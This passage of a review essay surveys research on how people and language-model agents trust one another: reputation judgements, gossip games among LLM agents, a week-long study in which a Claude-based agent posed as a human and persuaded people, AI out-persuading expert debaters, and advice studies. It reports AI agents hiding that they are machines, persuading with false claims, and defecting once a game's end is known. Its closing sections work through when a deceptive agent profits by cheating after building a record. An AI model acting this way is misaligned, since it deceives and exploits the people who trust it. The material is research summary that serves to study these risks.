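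These models had unusual training, so the dollar amounts are weak evidence about ordinary assistants. But ordinary models can also respond to who a partner is. Yan and colleagues found that stereotypes about warmth and competence predicted how trustworthy GPT-4.1 considered different kinds of players. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) cites research in which both people and language models trusted the same content more when its label named a human author.

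A judge must also decide what counts as good conduct. Pires and colleagues gave 21 language models 43,200 short scenes in which one person helps or refuses to help another, and asked whether the first person deserved a good or a bad reputation. Nearly all the models rated helping someone with a good reputation as good and refusing as bad. Their ratings differed when the second person had a bad reputation, a case for which the theory of indirect reciprocity distinguishes four rules.

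| Rule | Helping someone with a bad reputation | Refusing someone with a bad reputation | Simulated cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 96% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Image score | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |

The last column comes from a computer model of a population in which everyone agrees on each person's reputation. Shunning does badly there because anyone who meets a person with a bad reputation gets one too, however he acts. Most of the language models fell between image score and simple standing, and newer versions tended towards simple standing. Only Meta's Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging.

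The ranking changes when people form their own opinions. Suppose Ann thinks Carl is bad and Ben thinks he is good. If Ann refuses to help Carl, stern judging gives her a good reputation with those who share her view and a bad one with Ben, so the disagreement about Carl spreads to Ann. In the simulation, when people formed their own opinions, cooperation fell almost to zero under the rule used by Llama 3.3 70B. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule, which was close to image score, sustained more cooperation. People who consult different models could disagree in similar ways, although this was not tested with human participants.

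When Pires and colleagues told models that their goal was to maximise cooperation, the judgements of all the models they tested this way moved towards image score. Nearly all models also judged people somewhat differently depending on the gender and cultural background their names suggested. A platform that lets a model write its ratings would need to check for both effects.

### Simulated populations that gossip

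No published experiment seems to have let people choose among LLM agents with individual records. Harrell and Traeger leave tests with language models to future work, and Jiang and colleagues kept their candidates anonymous. Several teams have studied how language models respond to reputation by simulating populations in which every player is a model, but these simulations don't show how people would respond to the models.

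In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had LLM agents play a donation game. In each round, a donor can give up an amount *c* to give another player a larger benefit *b*. Players alternate between giving and receiving, and no pair meets twice, so direct reciprocity is impossible. Zhu and colleagues told every agent to look after its own interests.

Gossip can make donating worthwhile even for a selfish player. Suppose recipients report truthfully, and everyone refuses to help a player who has ever refused someone with a clean record. Let γ be how much a player values a point in the next round relative to a point now. A donor who cooperates pays *c* now and receives *b* in the next round, and this repeats for as long as the game lasts. A donor who refuses pays nothing and never receives anything again. Cooperating is at least as good when

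γ*b* − *c* ≥ 0, that is, when γ ≥ *c*/*b*.

If the game has a known last round, a selfish donor has no reason to give in that round, and the same reasoning then rules out giving in every earlier round. Without a known last round, cooperation is possible, but universal refusal remains an equilibrium because nobody gains by being the only donor, so the theory doesn't predict that people will cooperate.

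In the simulation, each recipient posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated in games without a known end, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
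| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning version | 0% | 100% |

A recipient here gains little by lying about a donor it will never meet again, although nothing prevents it from lying. Zhu and colleagues also added two agents that always refused to donate, praised each other and slandered everybody else. With most models, the honest agents compared the gossip with their own experience, stopped helping these two, and so still earned more than they did. Cooperation dropped sharply when the agents could post only a 1 or a 0 and had no agreed meaning for either.

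Models built to reason at length before answering responded most to incentives. They refused to cooperate when there was no gossip, and mostly refused even with gossip when they knew the game would end. A good record from such an agent may mean only that it has not yet had an incentive to cheat, and its behavior may change if its owner is about to close the business.

Reputation also helped buyers less in a simulated market for credence goods. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) had language models play both experts and customers for 16 rounds, with and without reputations. When experts aimed for the highest combined earnings, reputation reduced overcharging and undertreatment but led to more needlessly expensive treatments. Overall, dealing with the same customers repeatedly did little to keep experts honest, because the customers did not enforce honesty.

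## Persuasion and deception by agents that set out to win trust

Selectors in the selection game learned to trust the bots, which were trustworthy even though nobody had instructed them to win trust. A company, a political campaign or a criminal can also build an agent specifically to win people's trust, whether or not it is trustworthy. Deception in the games meant stating a false intention, but agents elsewhere can also lie about facts or about being a machine.

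### A week of texting with two strangers

In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer befriends or courts the victim by text for weeks, then steers them into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders of such operations, most of them trafficking survivors who had done the texting. In one operation the researchers mapped, 87% of the staff found victims and built up trust, and a few senior people took over when it was time to take the money. All 34 insiders interviewed since mid-2024 said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, for example to translate messages or draft replies. None described a language model handling the whole trust-building stage alone.

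To test whether a model could do that, Gressel and colleagues had 22 people text with each of two partners for at least 15 minutes a day for seven days. Participants believed that both partners were human, but one was an agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app.

Of the 22 participants, about 46% (roughly ten people) installed the app that the agent recommended, and 18% (four people) installed the one that the human recommended. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant, but that depends on how many of those four also installed the agent's app. A standard test for paired choices gives p = 0.03 if all four did and p = 0.18 if none did.

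The comparison has other weaknesses. The agent recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, and some people may have had more use for one of them. The human partners came from a university, had six hours of training and took part as one of their work duties, although Prada (2026), in *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers*, a VICE news report, calls them scammers. Real scammers have months of practice and face threats if they fail, so they might have done better.

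Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the agent, so it may have won more trust by being more available and attentive rather than by being better at manipulating people. That would not make scam victims any safer, since any such agent can be available all day.

In the survey at the end of the week, participants reported more trust in the agent overall (p = 0.007), most clearly in emotional trust and feeling connected. They also rated the agent higher on reliability, but that difference could be due to chance.

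During the week, some participants briefly suspected that the agent was a machine, usually because it knew so much, but nearly all of them decided it was human. When the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was a language model, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. The question was also much easier, because participants only had to say which of two partners seemed more like a machine, and half would have been right by guessing.

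The experiment shows that a language model could keep up a false identity for a week with people who had no reason to expect one. It can't show how often such an agent would succeed elsewhere, because it had so few participants, mostly from a university community. Installing a free app is also a small favour compared with handing over savings.

### AI against expert persuaders

Much larger experiments compare language models with people who are good at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of their four studies, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then texted with a partner who argued for that position, without being told whether the partner was a person or an AI, and rated their agreement again.

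The human persuaders included elite debaters, four of them world champions, and canvassers from a fundraising firm. The best in each expert group could win up to £1,000. The table shows how many points each group moved people's opinions, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
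| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching lasted about eight hours. Debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. Even so, no individual debater or online participant had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

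The AI's advantage disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write at human length and speed. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Under the limits, the estimated difference in persuasiveness between the AI and the coached debaters was zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

The slower AI also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75%, so false claims seem to have helped too. This is a correlation across just 13 groups, and Hackenburg and colleagues can't say whether each claim adds to the persuasive effect or a long list just makes a case look strong.

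Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether participants felt that the partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). Audiences are therefore unlikely to catch a dishonest persuader during the conversation.

In the fourth study, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, increased it by 21.3 pence. However, the canvassers had to type, and they may be more persuasive face to face.

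Most of the influence faded, though that would not help someone who had already sent money. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. When people got another £1 about four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

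In all these experiments, researchers chose the agent's goal, but agents can also act in ways that nobody approved. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) cites an incident report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, about an agent's unsanctioned behaviour during cyber testing.

### Trusted advice that did not change donations

People may trust a language model and still do what they would have done anyway. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The experimenters truthfully told those with an adviser whether it was a human or an AI, but only 64% of those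 with a human adviser believed it.

Participants rated the language model as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. The difference in trustworthiness (d = 0.92) means that a random person with the AI adviser would give a higher rating than a random person with a human adviser about 74% of the time. The AI also wrote far more, 525 words per conversation against 65. Yet donations did not differ significantly:

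| Adviser | Average donation |
|---|---|
| Language model | £25.80 |
| Another participant | £28.30 |
| Nobody | £30.40 |

Given the margin of error, AI advice could still have had a modest effect, lowering the average donation by about £8 or raising it by about £3 compared with human advice.

Maier and colleagues suggest that donations were similar because the advice was. Advisers who named an amount suggested £36.70 on average if they were AI and £35.90 if they were human. But this explanation needs a further assumption. Suppose a person plans to give *P*, the adviser suggests *S*, and the person gives the advice a weight *w* between 0 and 1. The donation is then

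*P* + *w*(*S* − *P*).

Someone who plans to give £20 and hears a suggestion of £36 gives £24 if the weight they put on the suggestion, *w*, is 0.25, and £28 if it is 0.5. If people gave the AI's advice more weight because they trusted it more, the same suggestion should have changed their donations more. The AI also named an amount about twice as often as human advisers did. Trust affects the donation unless the suggestion is close to what the person already planned.

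The AI probably stayed close to people's plans. In 87% of conversations, it explicitly or implicitly approved of what the person wanted to do, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the researchers asked the same model directly how to split the money, it gave all £97 to charity in 20 out of 20 attempts, so it wasn't pressing its own answer on participants. The fundraising AI in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues was trying to raise donations, and it succeeded. An adviser with its own aim could exploit trust that had no visible effect in the adviser study.

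### When stated trust predicts conduct

People's stated trust can differ from their behaviour because questionnaires and decisions often concern different things. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*. They had 2,400 people in six countries chat about everyday topics with a labelled chatbot running on GPT-4o. Participants got a plain version, one with a human name and a casual tone, one that was warm and asked personal follow-up questions, or one with all of these features.

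Participants then played a trust game in which they could send the chatbot up to 100 points. They also answered questions about how much they trusted it.

The most humanlike version seemed more human to participants and led them to write more messages, but they sent it almost exactly as many points as they sent the plain version. The sample was large enough to rule out all but a small effect on the amount sent. Participants did not report more trust overall either. They had learned before the game that the AI wanted to keep as many points as possible, so they had no good reason to expect a better return after a friendly chat about food. They also rated the humanlike version no more competent or intelligent than the plain one.

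Results within countries are less certain, because each version had only about 100 users per country. Brazilians reported more trust in humanlike versions, while Japanese participants reported less trust in the version with a human name and casual tone but no added warmth. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues treat these differences as exploratory, but the differences still suggest that a design that wins trust in one country may not do so in another.

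Distrust may also fail to change what people do. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an adviser assigned to argue for a particular answer. In one experiment, the adviser was a language model that had been either right about all of the first four questions or wrong about all of them. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that participants had been, on average, 95% sure of. The table shows how many participants switched to the wrong answer.

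| Adviser's first four answers | Participants learned the correct answer each time | Participants did not learn it |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, an adviser's bad record did not stop participants from following its advice, and the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment without feedback, participants rated the adviser that was always wrong as making more false statements than the one that was always right (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). But on the last question, 89% followed the adviser that was always wrong and 90% followed the one that was always right. Participants had been unsure of their own answers to that question, so a vague suspicion may not have been enough to make them resist a detailed argument.

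Stated trust is therefore most likely to predict what people do when the question matches the decision and the partner asks for something they wouldn't have done anyway. The scam experiment meets the second condition, since few people would have installed the app unprompted. It only partly meets the first. Participants felt closer to the agent, which may be enough for a small favour, but there was weaker evidence that they considered it more reliable. They also filled in the survey after the request, so some may have reported more trust because they had just done what the agent wanted.

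### Telling reliable agents from deceptive ones

Reply length would not help a selector tell an honest bot from a deceptive one, although it pointed to the more generous candidates in the selection game. In the last experiment by Jones and colleagues, the language model's messages were about four times as long as those of human advisers, and 94% of its partners said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI. People still ended up agreeing with the model 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers. Recognising that an adviser is an AI does not tell people whether it is trying to deceive them, and long replies full of claims also made AI persuasive in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

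Fluency may even remove a protection that people have against human liars. Human advisers in the same experiment persuaded people 65% of the time when they argued for a true answer but only 33% when they argued for a false one. They did worst (26%) with false answers they had rejected earlier, perhaps because they couldn't think of good arguments. The language model succeeded 78% of the time with true answers and 63% with false ones. The gap looks smaller for the model, but the experiment was too small to confirm this.

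Warmth can mislead people. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, participants considered advisers who agreed with them less manipulative, whether human or AI. Moderation software has a similar weakness, because a friendly message doesn't show that the sender will later ask for money. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 romance-scam conversations and ran them through moderation tools from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The tools flagged some of the conversations, but only because they mistook innocent messages for harmful ones.

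An explicit promise is cheap talk, so before the decision it is no better a cue than a vague one. It is more useful afterwards, because selectors can check "I'll return 20 points" against the actual return, which they can't do with "I'll be fair". Selectors in the labelled groups learned from feedback to trust the bots' promises, and the same feedback would have exposed bots that always cheated.

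However, people cannot tell from feedback alone why an agent was wrong. Participants who had learned the correct answers knew roughly how often their adviser had misled them, but they thought it was about as likely to have made mistakes as to have been told to argue for wrong answers. The difference matters because a deceptive agent can choose when to be wrong, while one that makes honest mistakes will probably keep making them at a similar rate.

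An agent that sets out to win trust may behave well until cheating is worth more. In Jones and colleagues' table, the adviser whose good record people had been able to check misled more of them than any other adviser did. Scammers use the same method when they let victims withdraw small profits before asking for larger sums. An agent can also give up little by waiting to cheat. In the selection game, a candidate that cheats at once gets 30 points and perhaps no further investments. One that first returns half of ten investments keeps 150 points, and if its record then attracts an investment of 100 points, it can take another 300.

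A customer who can't read an agent's intentions can still limit what it would gain by cheating. Suppose it usually returns half, and expects *n* more investments of 10 points if it stays honest and none if it cheats. Cheating on an investment of *x* points gains it an extra 1.5*x*, and losing the later investments costs it 15*n*, so even a selfish agent should stay honest as long as

1.5*x* < 15*n*, that is, when *x* < 10*n*.

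If the agent expects five more investments, the customer can risk just under 50 points at once. This works only if an agent that cheats loses its future business, and it won't lose that business if it can return under a new name.
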